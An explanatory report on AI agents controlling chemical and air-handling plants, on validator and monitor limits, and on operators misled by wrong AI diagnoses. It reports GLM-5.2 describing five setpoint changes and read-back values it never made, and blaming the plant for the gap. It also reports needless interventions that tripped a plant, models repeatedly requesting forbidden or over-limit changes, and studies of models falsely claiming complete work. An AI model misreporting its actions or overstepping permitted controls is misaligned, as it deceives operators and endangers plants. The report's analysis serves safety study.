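GLM-5.2 caused the second trip itself. The feed mixture was fluctuating at random, which ordinary control could handle, and the reactor pressure was normal. The plant would have kept running if the model had done nothing. Instead, the model diagnosed several faults at once. It switched on the override loops, cut production, switched on the composition trims and moved setpoints. The liquid levels became unstable, and after 16.5 hours the stripper had drained to its lower limit.

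In the third failure, GLM-5.2 correctly recognised a change in the feed mixture and switched on the composition trims. It then changed its diagnosis to a loss of feed, which had not happened, and the setpoint changes it made in response overfilled the stripper. Repeated calls let a model correct an early mistake, but it can also use them to replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one.

### How permitted actions add up to a trip

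The validator had approved every action that led to these trips. It checked one action at a time and simulated six hours ahead, but the failures took longer to develop. Its simulator also had no access to the true disturbance. It started from an estimate of the plant's current state and held the disturbance at its last inferred value.

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. A vessel holds 4.5 cubic metres of liquid, and the plant trips if the volume falls to 1 cubic metre. A disturbance missing from the simulator drains 0.1 cubic metres an hour for 24 hours. A language model takes two actions, six hours apart. Each lowers the volume by 1 cubic metre over the following six hours and then has no further effect.

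| Time | Level | Action | Predicted level six hours later | True level six hours later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 4.5 m³ | First | 3.5 m³ | 2.9 m³ |
| 6 hours | 2.9 m³ | Second | 1.9 m³ | 1.3 m³ |
| 12 hours | 1.3 m³ | None | 1.3 m³ | The plant trips after three hours |

The disturbance alone would have lowered the level to 2.1 cubic metres, and the two actions alone to 2.5. Together, they trip the plant after 15 hours, even though both actions passed the check. The validator would reject a third action of the same kind, but by then the plant trips even if nothing more is done, and the simulator does not predict that trip.

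Alhazmi describes the validator as an independent protection layer. It is separate from the language model, but the model tests its proposals on the same plant simulation that the validator uses, so an error in the simulation can make both the proposal and the check wrong. The rule on safety margins covered pressure and temperature but not liquid levels, and all three trips came from the level in the stripper. The prepared procedures, including the production cuts, did not go through the simulation. It is unclear whether extending the rule to liquid levels or simulating the procedures would have prevented a trip.

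Alhazmi suggests checking the plant's whole trajectory instead of each action separately. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends comparing the predicted trajectory with the real one while a slow action unfolds. In the invented example, the level after six hours is 2.9 cubic metres instead of the predicted 3.5, a clear sign that the simulator is missing something. Alhazmi's summary reported whether earlier actions had worked as predicted, but the validator had no rule to stop further actions if they had not. A simpler safeguard is to limit the total change as well as each step, as the software does at a working plant described in *Narrow and Deep* (2026).

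Even a perfect simulator would not prevent every shutdown. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested language models on an invented plant with a reactor and a distillation column. Without intervention, the plant stopped in 18 of 20 fault scenarios. One of the validators was an exact copy of the simulated plant, including its active faults, which no real operator has. When GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes, the plant stopped in nine scenarios without a validator and in five with the exact copy. In a second set-up with fewer decisions, it stopped in seven scenarios either way. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so small differences are weak evidence.

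Some of the runs without a simulation check resemble GLM-5.2's failures. In one, a hydrogen vent lost capacity, and the model repeatedly cut production and changed the pressure setpoint. The fault ended, but these changes had upset the balance between the reactor and the column, and a drum ran low enough to stop the plant. In another, the drum was leaking and the model lowered the drum's level setpoint. This made the control loop draw out even more liquid, and the plant stopped after 23 minutes instead of 46.

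Vyas and Mercangöz also tried using a second call to the same language model as the validator. With GPT-5 nano acting every five minutes, this raised the number of stops from 9 to 11. With the small model Llama 3.2 3B, it raised them from 13 to 15. The validator may miss the same errors as the model it checks. In other combinations, the second call made little difference or helped slightly.

### Unnecessary interventions

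The four configurations in Alhazmi's experiment intervened in 42 of the 60 runs in which the right response was to do nothing. Only the GLM-5.2 intervention described above tripped the plant, and Alhazmi concludes that unnecessary action is usually inconsequential. That is true if trips are the only concern, but a needless production cut still costs money.

The benchmark probably understates the problem. Five of its 13 scenarios needed no action, whereas a real plant is likely to have many more harmless disturbances than dangerous ones. Suppose it has 100 harmless disturbances for every dangerous one. Ordinary control then trips once, in the dangerous case. A language model that always handles the dangerous case, but trips the plant in one of every 60 harmless ones, causes

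100 ÷ 60 ≈ 1.7 trips.

One configuration failed once in 60 runs, which is too little to establish a reliable rate, and the other configurations had no such failure. But a model with this failure rate does more harm than good once harmless disturbances outnumber dangerous ones by more than 60 to one, however well it handles emergencies.

In a real plant, a working trip prevents the accident, so these failures would mainly cause lost production. They still carry some risk because, as Alhazmi points out, process-safety incidents are concentrated during shutdowns and start-ups.

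### Can the model replace the operator?

Alhazmi also tested a table of fixed rules in place of a language model. It cut production when pressure became critical, switched on the extra components when alarms persisted, and adjusted the matching setpoint when a level alarm sounded. He wrote the rules from general practice and did not tune them to the scenarios. With the same summary, actions and validator as the language models, the table kept the plant within its limits as well as the best of them did.

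This is not very surprising, since the plant never tripped when both extra components were left on permanently. The experiment shows that a language model can tell when to use protections that engineers have already designed, but not that it can handle a fault nobody prepared for. Alhazmi acknowledges this and calls such faults a harder test. They are also the main reason to want a language model. In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues advise against using one where a set of rules already covers the problem.

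Alhazmi replies that the language model correctly identified what was wrong and the rules did not. At high effort, Claude Sonnet 5 named the right cause in all 15 runs that tripped ordinary control, while the rule table did so in two. The scoring was generous, however, because a run counted as correct if any of the model's diagnoses matched, even if a later diagnosis differed. By that standard, GLM-5.2 diagnosed the fault correctly in the third failure. Alhazmi reports that accuracy was consistently lower when only the final diagnosis counted. Four of the five scenarios also involved a wrong feed mixture, so a program that always gave this answer would probably have scored 12 out of 15.

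Language models did worse in another test on the same simulated plant. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, asked seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5, to choose among six possible causes in 150 simulated runs. They were right 65 per cent of the time, while a simple statistical classifier trained on earlier runs was right 83 per cent of the time. When Kim showed the models the classifier's answer, they reached 77 per cent, still below the classifier's own score. In 295 cases a model was wrong on its own and the classifier was right, and in 140 of those the model still got the answer wrong after seeing the classifier's. Kim's models had one attempt at each answer, which explains some of the gap with Alhazmi's result. But Kim's results suggest that 15 out of 15 is not a good guide to how often a single diagnosis will be right.

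Alhazmi also tested whether the good results came from the validator rejecting bad proposals until the model made an acceptable one. He repeated the 39 runs with his best model, first without the simulation check and then with no validator at all, and the plant never tripped. In the original runs, the simulation check had rejected nothing, and the fixed rules had rejected only three proposals, all at or just beyond a limit. This is good evidence that the model's decisions were responsible for the results, but it is no evidence that the validator can stop a dangerous decision. Alhazmi removed the validator only for the configuration that had performed best, and even then the model could not move valves directly and could still try actions in the simulator. In the runs that failed, the validator was active and did not prevent the failure.

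A bigger problem for a claim about replacing humans is that Alhazmi compared the models with ordinary control, engineered protections and fixed rules, but not with operators, although other researchers have had people diagnose faults on the same simulated plant. Operators might also have prevented all 15 trips, particularly with hours to respond and two ready-made remedies, or they might have done worse. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much safety a company would gain or lose by leaving the operator out. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026), a doctoral thesis on similar systems for factories, still lists the need for human intervention in safety-critical conditions as a limitation.

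Alhazmi also simulated no sensor or valve faults, so the summary never contained a false reading like the one from the stuck level gauge at Buncefield. By the same calculation as for Yokkaichi, 39 independent runs without a trip would not rule out a failure rate of 7 per cent. These runs were not fully independent, because they repeated 13 situations with different noise. Alhazmi does not claim a formal safety guarantee and says that nobody has measured how well such results carry over to a real plant.

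An early, orderly shutdown could have made some of the failures less abrupt. The models could order one at any time, but Alhazmi scored this as a failure and instructed them not to shut down if they expected a problem to peak below the limit. None ever ordered one, even in the three runs that ended in a trip. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) instead had a separate safety system take over their simulated units if the language model found no acceptable plan within a fixed time.

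A time limit of this kind matters more on a faster plant. Alhazmi applied each action after a fixed delay of three simulated minutes, however long the model took. In *OperAItor*, the simulated clock stopped while the models worked. One of them, Mistral 7B running on a local computer, averaged nearly seven minutes per decision when the exact copy of the plant checked its proposals. In the fastest scenario, the plant tripped less than seven minutes after a pump failed.

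## Language models changing settings on a working air-handling plant

In *Narrow and Deep*, Younghwan Joo and Sung-il Kim of the Korea Institute of Energy Research gave language models direct control of one setpoint at a time on a working air-handling plant, whereas Alhazmi's models controlled only a simulation. The models reached the target in 12 of 14 runs, but in at least four runs their output described setting changes they had never made. Such live tests are rare. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies on heating, ventilation and air conditioning published up to March 2026. Four had reached the pilot stage, and none reported sustained operation.

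### The plant and the two tasks

Battery factories need very dry air, and conditioning it takes roughly 43 per cent of the energy used to make the cells, according to *Automated generation of experimentally validated digital twins* (Joo, Han and colleagues, 2026). The institute's plant supplies dry air to a test chamber. It consists of commercial equipment, and several research groups use it daily. A rotating wheel of moisture-absorbing material dries the air until frost would form only at about −40 °C. Two thirds of the dried air then passes a cooling coil, heaters and a humidifier on its way to the chamber. Heaters warm the rest to about 130 °C before it flows back through the wheel to drive out the absorbed moisture.

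In the first task, the model had to make the air leaving the chamber slightly more humid, raising its dew point (the temperature at which moisture starts to condense) from below −24 °C to between −24 and −21 °C. The model could change only the humidity setpoint, between 3 and 7 per cent. In the second task, it had to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C, and anything from 0.3 to 0.9 °C counted as success. It could change only the temperature setpoint of the supply air, between 15 and 21 °C. Every ten minutes, software prompted the model to continue, and after each run the software restored the original setpoint.

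GLM-5.2 performed both tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a proprietary OpenAI model, performed only the dew-point task. GLM-5.2 was also in charge during two of the three trips in Alhazmi's simulation.

A validator stood between the models and the plant. It used fixed rules, without the simulation check in Alhazmi's experiment, and let a command through only if

- it named the setpoint permitted for that run,
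- the value was within the permitted range,
- no person had recently changed a setting on the plant, and
- the change respected limits on step size, hourly change, cumulative change and the waiting time between changes.

The validator then wrote the value to the controller, read it back and logged the command. It also logged every refusal.

### How well the models controlled the plant

All eight dew-point runs reached the band within 15 to 21 minutes of the first accepted command and stayed there. In one, GLM-5.2 raised the humidity setpoint from 5 to 6 per cent, then lowered it to 5.5 when the dew point approached the upper part of the band. The control was competent, though the task was undemanding. The sensors are accurate only to within 2 °C, as Joo and colleagues note, so the true dew point may sometimes have been outside the 3 °C-wide band.

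Four of the six temperature runs reached their band, 57 to 65 minutes after the first command. It is less clear how much of this warming the models caused. According to Joo and Kim, the chamber eventually warms by 0.15 to 0.2 °C for each degree added to the supply-air setpoint, with a time constant of about three hours, and the cumulative limit was 3 °C. If the response is exponential, a model that used all three degrees at once would have warmed the chamber after an hour by at most

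3 × 0.2 × (1 − e^(−1/3)) ≈ 0.17 °C,

which is little more than half of the 0.3 °C required. Either the chamber responds faster than these figures imply, or something else was warming it too.

A drift of this kind probably hindered the two unsuccessful runs. Both began on weekdays after other researchers' experiments had left the chamber warmer than its equilibrium, so it would have been cooling while the model was supposed to warm it. One run ended after 41 minutes, and in the other the model sent no command for three hours. Joo and Kim conclude that neither run shows whether the target could have been reached. Comparison runs with an unchanged setpoint would have helped to separate the models' effect from the drift.

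### Why the validator refused 25 commands

Of the 61 commands that reached the validator, it refused 25.

| Reason for refusal | Commands |
|---|---|
| Chilled-water setpoint, not permitted in the run | 11 |
| Drying-wheel setpoint, not permitted in the run | 3 |
| Fan setpoint, not permitted in the run | 1 |
| Cumulative change too large | 9 |
| Single step too large | 1 |

Joo and Kim had told the models only the goal, so the models had to learn from refusals which setpoint they could use and what its limits were. This makes the refusal rate of 41 per cent less alarming. Trying to change the chilled-water setpoint was reasonable, because chilled water cools the coil, which cools the supply air that sets the chamber's temperature. The plant description advised adjusting the chilled-water and supply-air setpoints together, so an engineer with the same instructions might well have tried it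 too.

A model with a good description of how equipment is connected will find more settings that could help it reach its goal. The description may not specify which settings the model is allowed to change or who else depends on them. The institute's chiller serves only this plant, but in a factory where one chiller cools several rooms, a model could correct the temperature in one room and disrupt it in all the others.

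The requests refused for exceeding the cumulative limit are harder to excuse. One temperature run ended after five refusals in a row because GLM-5.2 kept requesting changes after reaching the limit, even though it had already been refused often enough that it should have stopped.

Fixed limits also let many bad commands through. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes a validator for a laboratory apparatus that traps charged atoms. It caps the radio-frequency power, for example, but does not check whether an experiment makes sense. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), Penkov, Fu and colleagues had a language model write recipes for a machine that builds mirrors from layers a few nanometres thick. The machine's interlocks applied to the model's commands just as they did to a human operator's. With the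 calibration figures given to the model, the thickness of the repeating layers was still 20 per cent off target. The interlocks could not have caught this error, because the recipe put no equipment at risk. Two rounds of measurement and correction reduced the error to 0.79 per cent.

### The effect of written plant knowledge

The plant description that led the models to the chilled water also improved their diagnoses. Joo and Kim tested this separately on nine tasks replayed from the plant's records, five about reading instruments and four about past incidents. Each task could lead to a plausible misjudgment. In one, the drying wheel had stopped twice outside its schedule, which looked like a fault, but the unit's automatic control had stopped it.

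Four open-weight models avoided the main misjudgment in 60.5 per cent of trials when they had only the names and units of the measurements. The rate rose to 80.2 per cent when Joo and Kim added about 45,000 characters of text on the plant's sensors, known faults, connections and past incidents. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this gain is wide, from 3 to 38 percentage points. With the text, the smallest model scored higher overall than the largest did without it, although the largest has about 80 times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

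The gain came mostly from tasks whose answer was in the text. In three such tasks, the rate rose by 45 to 70 points. In the two incidents whose lessons were missing from the text, it rose by 13 points in one and fell by 3 in the other. This is good evidence that models can use what engineers have written down about a plant, but it gives little reason to expect them to diagnose correctly a fault that nobody has seen.

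The information also had to be in the prompt. When Joo and Kim left the lessons in the plant's operating journal and gave the models a search tool, the models searched in only 4 of 80 incident trials. In one incident, the remedy was to switch the drying unit from automatic to manual. The models earned full marks for this remedy when the lesson was in their prompt, but 41 per cent when it was only in the journal.

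A company that relies on such a description has to keep it up to date. The institute's operators know, for example, that the dew-point sensor inside the chamber reads high. If a technician replaced the sensor and nobody updated the description, a model could treat a correct reading as too high.

### Changes reported but never made

The worst false reports came from a temperature run in which GLM-5.2 reported five setpoint changes during a period of 3 hours and 10 minutes when it sent no command. For four of them it also gave a read-back value, a number supposedly read from the controller to confirm the change. Twice the model detected that the setpoint had not changed, but attributed the difference to the plant. This appears to be one of the two runs that missed their target.

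Two language models checked the factual claims in each response against the prompt and the tool outputs from the same turn. Neither source supported 24 to 68 per cent of the claims in GLM-5.2's runs, compared with 4 to 19 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol read the plant's data in every turn, whereas GLM-5.2 often described the plant without calling a tool. In two runs, the software put the current readings in every prompt and prompted GLM-5.2 again when it answered without a tool call. In those runs, 31 to 38 per cent of its claims were unsupported, compared with 47 to 59 per cent in similar runs, but the two runs with these changes were also shorter.

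These percentages are not error rates, because a correct reading carried over from an earlier turn could also count as unsupported. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two judges, so it scored its own runs. The other judge, Claude Opus 5.5, gave very similar scores for whole runs (correlation 0.98), but the two agreed less on individual turns. Joo and Kim also settled the scoring rule while the runs were under way. The gap between the models is large enough that it is probably real, but its exact size is not reliable.

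GPT-5.6 Sol's better record at the plant may also owe more to reading the data every turn than to a general tendency to report accurately. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files and checked which files each had opened. In 67.9 per cent of runs the model left at least one file unopened, and four out of five of the reports from those runs either claimed a complete review or failed to mention the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol falsely claimed a complete review in 58 per cent of its incomplete runs, and GLM-5.3, a later version of the Korean experiment's main model, did so in 52 per cent. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found that 10.3 per cent of user-reported failures were actions that an AI reported but never performed.

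Some false reports start when a tool fails without reporting an error. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found that the older model Gemini 2.5 Flash never misreported a failure that the tool had marked as an error. When the tool returned a success status with the value blacked out, 45 per cent of the answers were dishonest by the study's definition. Requiring the model to state first whether the retrieval had worked cut the overall rate of dishonest answers from 14.1 to 0.87 per cent. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, added a monitor, written mostly in ordinary code, that compared answers with tool outputs. Fabricated answers fell from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent of runs.

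These remedies may not be enough at a plant. GLM-5.2 reported five changes for which it had sent no command, so there was no failed command to detect. A check would have to look for a command matching each reported setpoint change.

### How a false report could mislead an operator

No operator is known to have acted on the Korean reports, so what follows is inference. In the earlier example of an invented reactor whose coolant flow has been cut, the operator could decide after 20 minutes to restore the flow and ask an AI to do it instead of doing it by hand. At minute 23, the AI could report that the coolant setpoint is back to normal and give a read-back value without having sent any command.

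Cooling takes four minutes to take effect, so the rising temperature looks normal until minute 27. Restoring the coolant by hand takes seven minutes, including that delay. With a process safety time of 37.5 minutes, the operator has to start by minute 30.5. That leaves three and a half minutes to notice that the temperature is still rising, doubt the report and find the real setpoint. If the AI attributes the problem to the plant, as GLM-5.2 did, the operator may spend those minutes looking for a stuck valve.

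A false report can also lead to further wrong actions. In a booking test described in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a model reported a payment confirmation that had never appeared, then created real calendar entries from reservation details it had never seen. At a plant, an operator who wrongly thinks one setpoint has been raised might raise another to compensate. If somebody later makes the first change, the effects of the two changes add up.

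An operator can detect the false report by reading the setpoint directly from the controller, which stores it independently of anything the model writes. In the reactor example, the operator would see the wrong value at minute 23 and have seven and a half minutes to start the correction. The validator's log provides another check. In the worst Korean run, it would have contained no commands matching the five reported changes. Joo and Kim recommend treating this log, rather than the model's account, as the record of what was done.

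The read-back has to reach the operator without passing through the model, which can invent the value or explain it away. There is some evidence that independent checking helps. In Advani (2026), *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, false claims of success accounted for 45 to 47 per cent of failures in simulated airline and retail service, but 3 per cent in telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the result. The simulations differed in other ways, so checking may not explain the whole difference. Advani also found that language models were poor at spotting these false claims, which is a reason to have ordinary software compare the reported setpoint with the real one.

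Read-back also catches commands that a model sent but that had no effect. Penkov and colleagues report that the mirror machine's control software accepted one wrongly formatted command and then discarded it without a log entry. The power supply stayed off, although the command appeared to have worked. But a correct setpoint shows only the controller's target. The mirror machine acknowledged an abort command long before the shutdown, which took about 30 seconds, was complete. An operator who needs to know whether a reactor is cooling also has to check the temperature and the coolant flow.

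## Operators who are given a wrong diagnosis by an AI tool

A wrong diagnosis can mislead an operator about the whole plant, not just one setpoint, and acting on it may make the fault worse. Ung (2025) tested this on a simulated chemical plant in a doctoral thesis at Polytechnique Montréal, *Effects of Automated Diagnostic Tools on Human Performance during Failure Management*. When the diagnostic tool named the wrong cause, 17 of 20 participants took the wrong corrective action, although they knew that the AI could make mistakes. The participants were students and the AI was a script, so the exact figure is a poor guide to how often professional operators would make the same mistake. But few other experiments have measured how people respond to a wrong diagnosis during an alarm.

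### Alarm floods and situation awareness

Operators most need a diagnosis during an alarm flood, when they receive more alarms than they can handle. The usual definition is more than ten alarms in ten minutes. One fault can upset dozens of measurements in connected equipment, and each may have its own alarm. In older control rooms, adding an alarm meant fitting another light on a crowded panel. Engineers can now add an alarm by setting a limit in software, and some plants have accumulated thousands of them.

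In 1994, long before control rooms had AI assistants, two operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, received 275 alarms in the ten minutes before an explosion, about one every two seconds. According to Ung, up to 80 per cent of the alarms in such an event are redundant or a nuisance. Alarms also appear in the order that measurements cross their limits, so the list may not show the cause.

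Software can compare a new alarm flood with earlier ones and name the likely fault. One such method, tested on an offshore oil and gas separation plant, was right 92.2 per cent of the time on average, or wrong in about one flood in 13. These methods cannot name the cause of a flood unlike any in their records.

A wrong diagnosis damages what psychologists call situation awareness. Mica Endsley, who developed the standard model, divides it into perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. When the AI in the earlier example wrongly attributes a high reading to a faulty thermometer, the operator still sees the reading but misunderstands it, and so no longer expects danger.

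### A correct diagnosis

Both of Ung's experiments used the Tennessee Eastman process, the simulated plant on which Alhazmi tested language models. The participants were chemical-engineering students, mostly in their twenties, with little experience of real plants. They watched the simulation on two screens and could change valves and setpoints. A training video had shown them four faults, including the two they later faced.

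In the easier fault, the plant lost its supply of one reactant, and the first alarm was for a low flow of that reactant. In the harder fault, the ratio between two reactants changed, and the alarms came from other measurements that the change had affected.

The diagnostic tool displayed a message after the third alarm and updated it after the sixth, ninth and twelfth. It listed up to three possible causes with a percentage for each, and a button highlighted the related alarms. Participants believed this was an AI, but the researchers had written every message in advance. Researchers often test a design this way before anyone builds it, and here it ensured that everyone saw the same errors. The experiments therefore cannot show how often a real AI would be wrong.

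In the first experiment, each of the 20 participants handled one fault with a correct diagnosis from the tool and the other with the tool switched off. Ung paused the simulator three times in each run, blanked the screens and asked six questions about the state of the plant. Participants scored higher overall with the tool. It also helped them predict what would happen next with the harder fault, but made no significant difference to their predictions with the easier one, perhaps because the first alarm had already given the answer.

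The evidence for these benefits is weaker than Ung suggests. Ung states in the thesis abstract that the tool reduced workload, but the analysis found no significant effect. After the harder fault, participants' average awareness score was 73 per cent with the tool and 88 per cent without it, yet Ung describes this as an improvement. Either the labels are swapped or the tool left participants with a poorer understanding. Ung also doesn't report how many participants fixed the fault, so the experiment can't show that a correct diagnosis led to better repairs.

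### A wrong diagnosis

The second experiment also had 20 participants. Each received a correct diagnosis for one fault and a wrong diagnosis for the other. The alarms and readings were the same whether the diagnosis was correct or wrong, and participants could work out the true cause from them. The tool named a cause but left the participant to choose the remedy.

| | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis |
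|---|---|---|
| Average time to act, harder fault | 64.3 seconds | 141.4 seconds |
| Average time to act, easier fault | 67.9 seconds | 173.8 seconds |
| Participants who took the right action | 11 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Average workload rating, out of 100 | 63.8 | 68.2 |

Participants took more than twice as long to act when the diagnosis was wrong. They scored lower on all three levels of situation awareness, both during the alarm flood and after they took corrective action. The difference in workload was not statistically significant, so people may not notice that a wrong diagnosis has made their job harder.

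Each comparison of response times was between two separate groups of ten participants, but Ung used paired tests, which would be right if every participant had faced each fault under both conditions. The differences are large enough that they would probably still be statistically significant in an unpaired test.

According to Ung, 85 per cent of participants followed the wrong diagnosis. However, she graded each corrective action only as right or wrong, and many participants got it wrong even with a correct diagnosis. The thesis does not state how many, but it gives an odds ratio of 6.93, which matches 11 successes out of 20:

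(11 ÷ 9) ÷ (3 ÷ 17) ≈ 6.93.

Nine participants failed even with good advice, presumably because they did not know what to do about the fault. Some of the 17 who failed with bad advice may have had the same problem. The rise in the failure rate from 45 to 85 per cent, which is still very large, is therefore a better estimate of the harm done by the wrong diagnosis.

Participants reported less trust in the AI after a wrong diagnosis, and Ung sees a disconnect between this and their behaviour. But they filled in the trust questionnaire at the end of each run, after they had acted and perhaps seen that the plant was not recovering. They may have trusted the tool when they acted and lost that trust afterwards. The slow responses are better evidence that some participants doubted the tool at the time, although their doubts rarely led them to the right action.

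Acting on an AI tool's wrong diagnosis is a form of automation bias. Psychologists call this an error of commission, as distinct from an error of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not report it. Ung suggests that an alarm flood encourages errors of commission because the fault in the plant masks the fault in the AI. An operator busy stabilising the process has little attention left for checking the tool, and nothing on the screen shows that the tool has failed.

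### A wrong aid compared with no aid

Every participant in the second experiment had a diagnosis, so the results cannot show whether a wrong diagnosis is worse than none. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) reports an earlier process-control experiment that addressed this. Participants used a correct aid for several trials, after which it either disappeared or gave a wrong answer. Both failures hurt performance, but the wrong answer reduced diagnostic accuracy much more. People who lose their aid at least know that they have to find the fault themselves.

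Whether a plant is better off with a fallible tool depends on how often the tool is right and how well operators manage alone. Ung's failure rates can illustrate this. If the tool is right with probability a, the overall failure rate is

0.45a + 0.85(1 − a) = 0.85 − 0.40a.

If operators fail half the time without a tool, the tool must be right more than 87.5 per cent of the time to reduce failures. At 92.2 per cent, the accuracy of the offshore method, the failure rate would be 48 per cent, only two percentage points lower. If unaided operators fail 60 per cent of the time, even a tool that is right in only two cases out of three is worth having. A company therefore can't tell from its AI's accuracy alone whether the tool has made the control room safer.

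### Working AI at a simulated formaldehyde plant

Researchers in Turin, Dublin and elsewhere tested a working AI system on a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes the full design, which had 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, in four groups of 23. The first group had an unsorted alarm list and paper procedures. The second had the alarms sorted by importance, the third also had the procedures on screen, and the fourth had an AI assistant as well.

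The assistant was mainly a dynamic influence diagram, not a language model. The researchers built this probability model largely from the physics of the process. It predicted the next ten minutes and compared the expected costs of different actions, including the cost of a tank explosion. It then recommended a range, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour, and a reinforcement-learning controller proposed a specific value. The software discarded any value outside the range.

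*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) compared 25 participants who had the assistant with 23 who did not. The table shows how long participants took to switch the affected equipment to manual control.

| Fault | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure control failed | 276 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Main nitrogen supply failed | 267 seconds | 63 seconds |
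| Temperature control failed, with an alarm flood | 190 seconds | 117 seconds (not significant) |

The AI clearly sped up participants' reactions to the two simpler faults. It helped least during the alarm flood, which doesn't fit well with Ung's finding that a diagnostic tool is most useful for complicated faults. Part of the reason may be that nobody could repair the third fault from the control room. Participants had to keep the reactor from overheating while a field operator worked on it, so a quick diagnosis was less useful.

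Participants with the AI reacted faster but showed significantly lower situation awareness when researchers questioned them during the runs. In a questionnaire afterwards, both groups rated their own awareness about equally. If the live questions were the better measure, people with the AI understood less without realising it. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that working through a procedure takes longer but teaches the operator more about the situation.

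Other results from the programme are less clear. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), a study of 47 participants on the same simulator, reports increased awareness in its abstract but warns of reduced awareness in its introduction. The claim that the AI lowered workload is also weakly supported. Mietkiewicz and colleagues found lower frustration and a borderline difference in heart rate, but no significant difference in the overall workload score.

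None of these runs tested a persistent wrong diagnosis. In the second fault, though, the assistant first diagnosed a control valve fault. Ten seconds later, the nitrogen flow was still too low, so the assistant changed its diagnosis to a failed supply and recommended the backup. An AI that checks its diagnosis against the plant's response can sometimes correct itself before the operator makes a serious mistake. This works only if the plant responds quickly and the first action does no harm.

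### Losing practice

The experiments at the formaldehyde plant lasted about two hours, including an hour of training, so they could show a loss of awareness during one incident but not the loss of skill that comes from relying on automation for years.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including the hardest and least predictable cases. But operators build their skill on ordinary cases, which the automation now handles. When the automation fails, they have to take over with less practice, after something has already gone wrong. They also need time to work out what state the plant is in, which they would have known if they had been controlling it themselves.

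Operators get less practice as automation improves, so Bainbridge concluded that a highly reliable system may need the greatest investment in training. The same argument applies to diagnosis, because a tool that recognises familiar alarm floods leaves operators to diagnose the unfamiliar ones after years of letting it diagnose the rest. At Yokkaichi, where a person has to take over two valves if the AI is stopped, regular sessions of manual control would preserve the skill but lose some of the steam that the AI saves.

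### Experts and ignored advice

Experienced operators may be much harder to mislead than students. Ung acknowledges that her participants lacked the practical knowledge to judge the tool's output. They also had only one other run for comparison, so they had little chance to learn the tool's weaknesses. Someone who has seen a real feed failure might reject a diagnosis that doesn't match the flow readings.

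Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed operators in a nuclear control-room simulator. They did not find the trade-off that laboratory studies had suggested, in which more automation improves routine performance but makes people worse at handling the automation's failures. Their study was about automation in general, not wrong AI diagnoses, but it is a good reason not to apply results from students directly to a control room.

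Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed earlier studies and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices. Experience with a tool can also put an expert at a disadvantage, because someone who has seen it be right a hundred times has good reason to believe it the next time, even when it is wrong.

Teaching operators to distrust the AI would create a different problem, because they could then ignore advice that would help them. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) observed in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that many participants preferred the on-screen procedures to the AI's advice. Some used the AI only when they realised they had no time for the full procedure. Others tried to follow both, thought the two conflicted and abandoned the AI, which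 hurt their performance. Participants who could not tell whether their actions were working sometimes abandoned the recommended steps and tried others, including wrong ones.

A calculation shows how costly indiscriminate doubt could be. Suppose a tool diagnoses 1,000 alarm floods and is wrong in 78 of them, the same rate as the offshore method. An operator is suspicious of 60 per cent of the wrong diagnoses and 15 per cent of the right ones:

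- wrong diagnoses doubted: 0.60 × 78 ≈ 47
- right diagnoses doubted: 0.15 × 922 ≈ 138

About three quarters of the operator's doubts are therefore about correct diagnoses, even though the operator is four times as likely to doubt a wrong diagnosis as a right one. If rejecting a right diagnosis were as serious as accepting a wrong one, rejecting every doubted diagnosis would do more harm than good. When in doubt, the operator should instead check another reading if there is time.

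### When human approval is an independent check

Companies often respond to the risk of a wrong AI output by requiring a person to approve it. This adds protection only if the person can catch the AI's errors. If the misled operator in the earlier reactor example failed 85 per cent of the time, the accident frequency would be

0.1 × 0.85 × 0.01 = 0.00085 a year,

close to the worst case of 0.001. Professionals would probably do better than Ung's students, but nobody should assume that they keep their usual failure rate of one in ten.

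An operator approving an action needs evidence that did not come from the AI. For a cooling fault, this could be the flow reading and the reading from a second thermometer on a separate circuit. The AI's own explanation is not separate evidence, and neither is a highlighted list of the alarms that support its diagnosis, since the operator also needs to see the alarms that contradict it.

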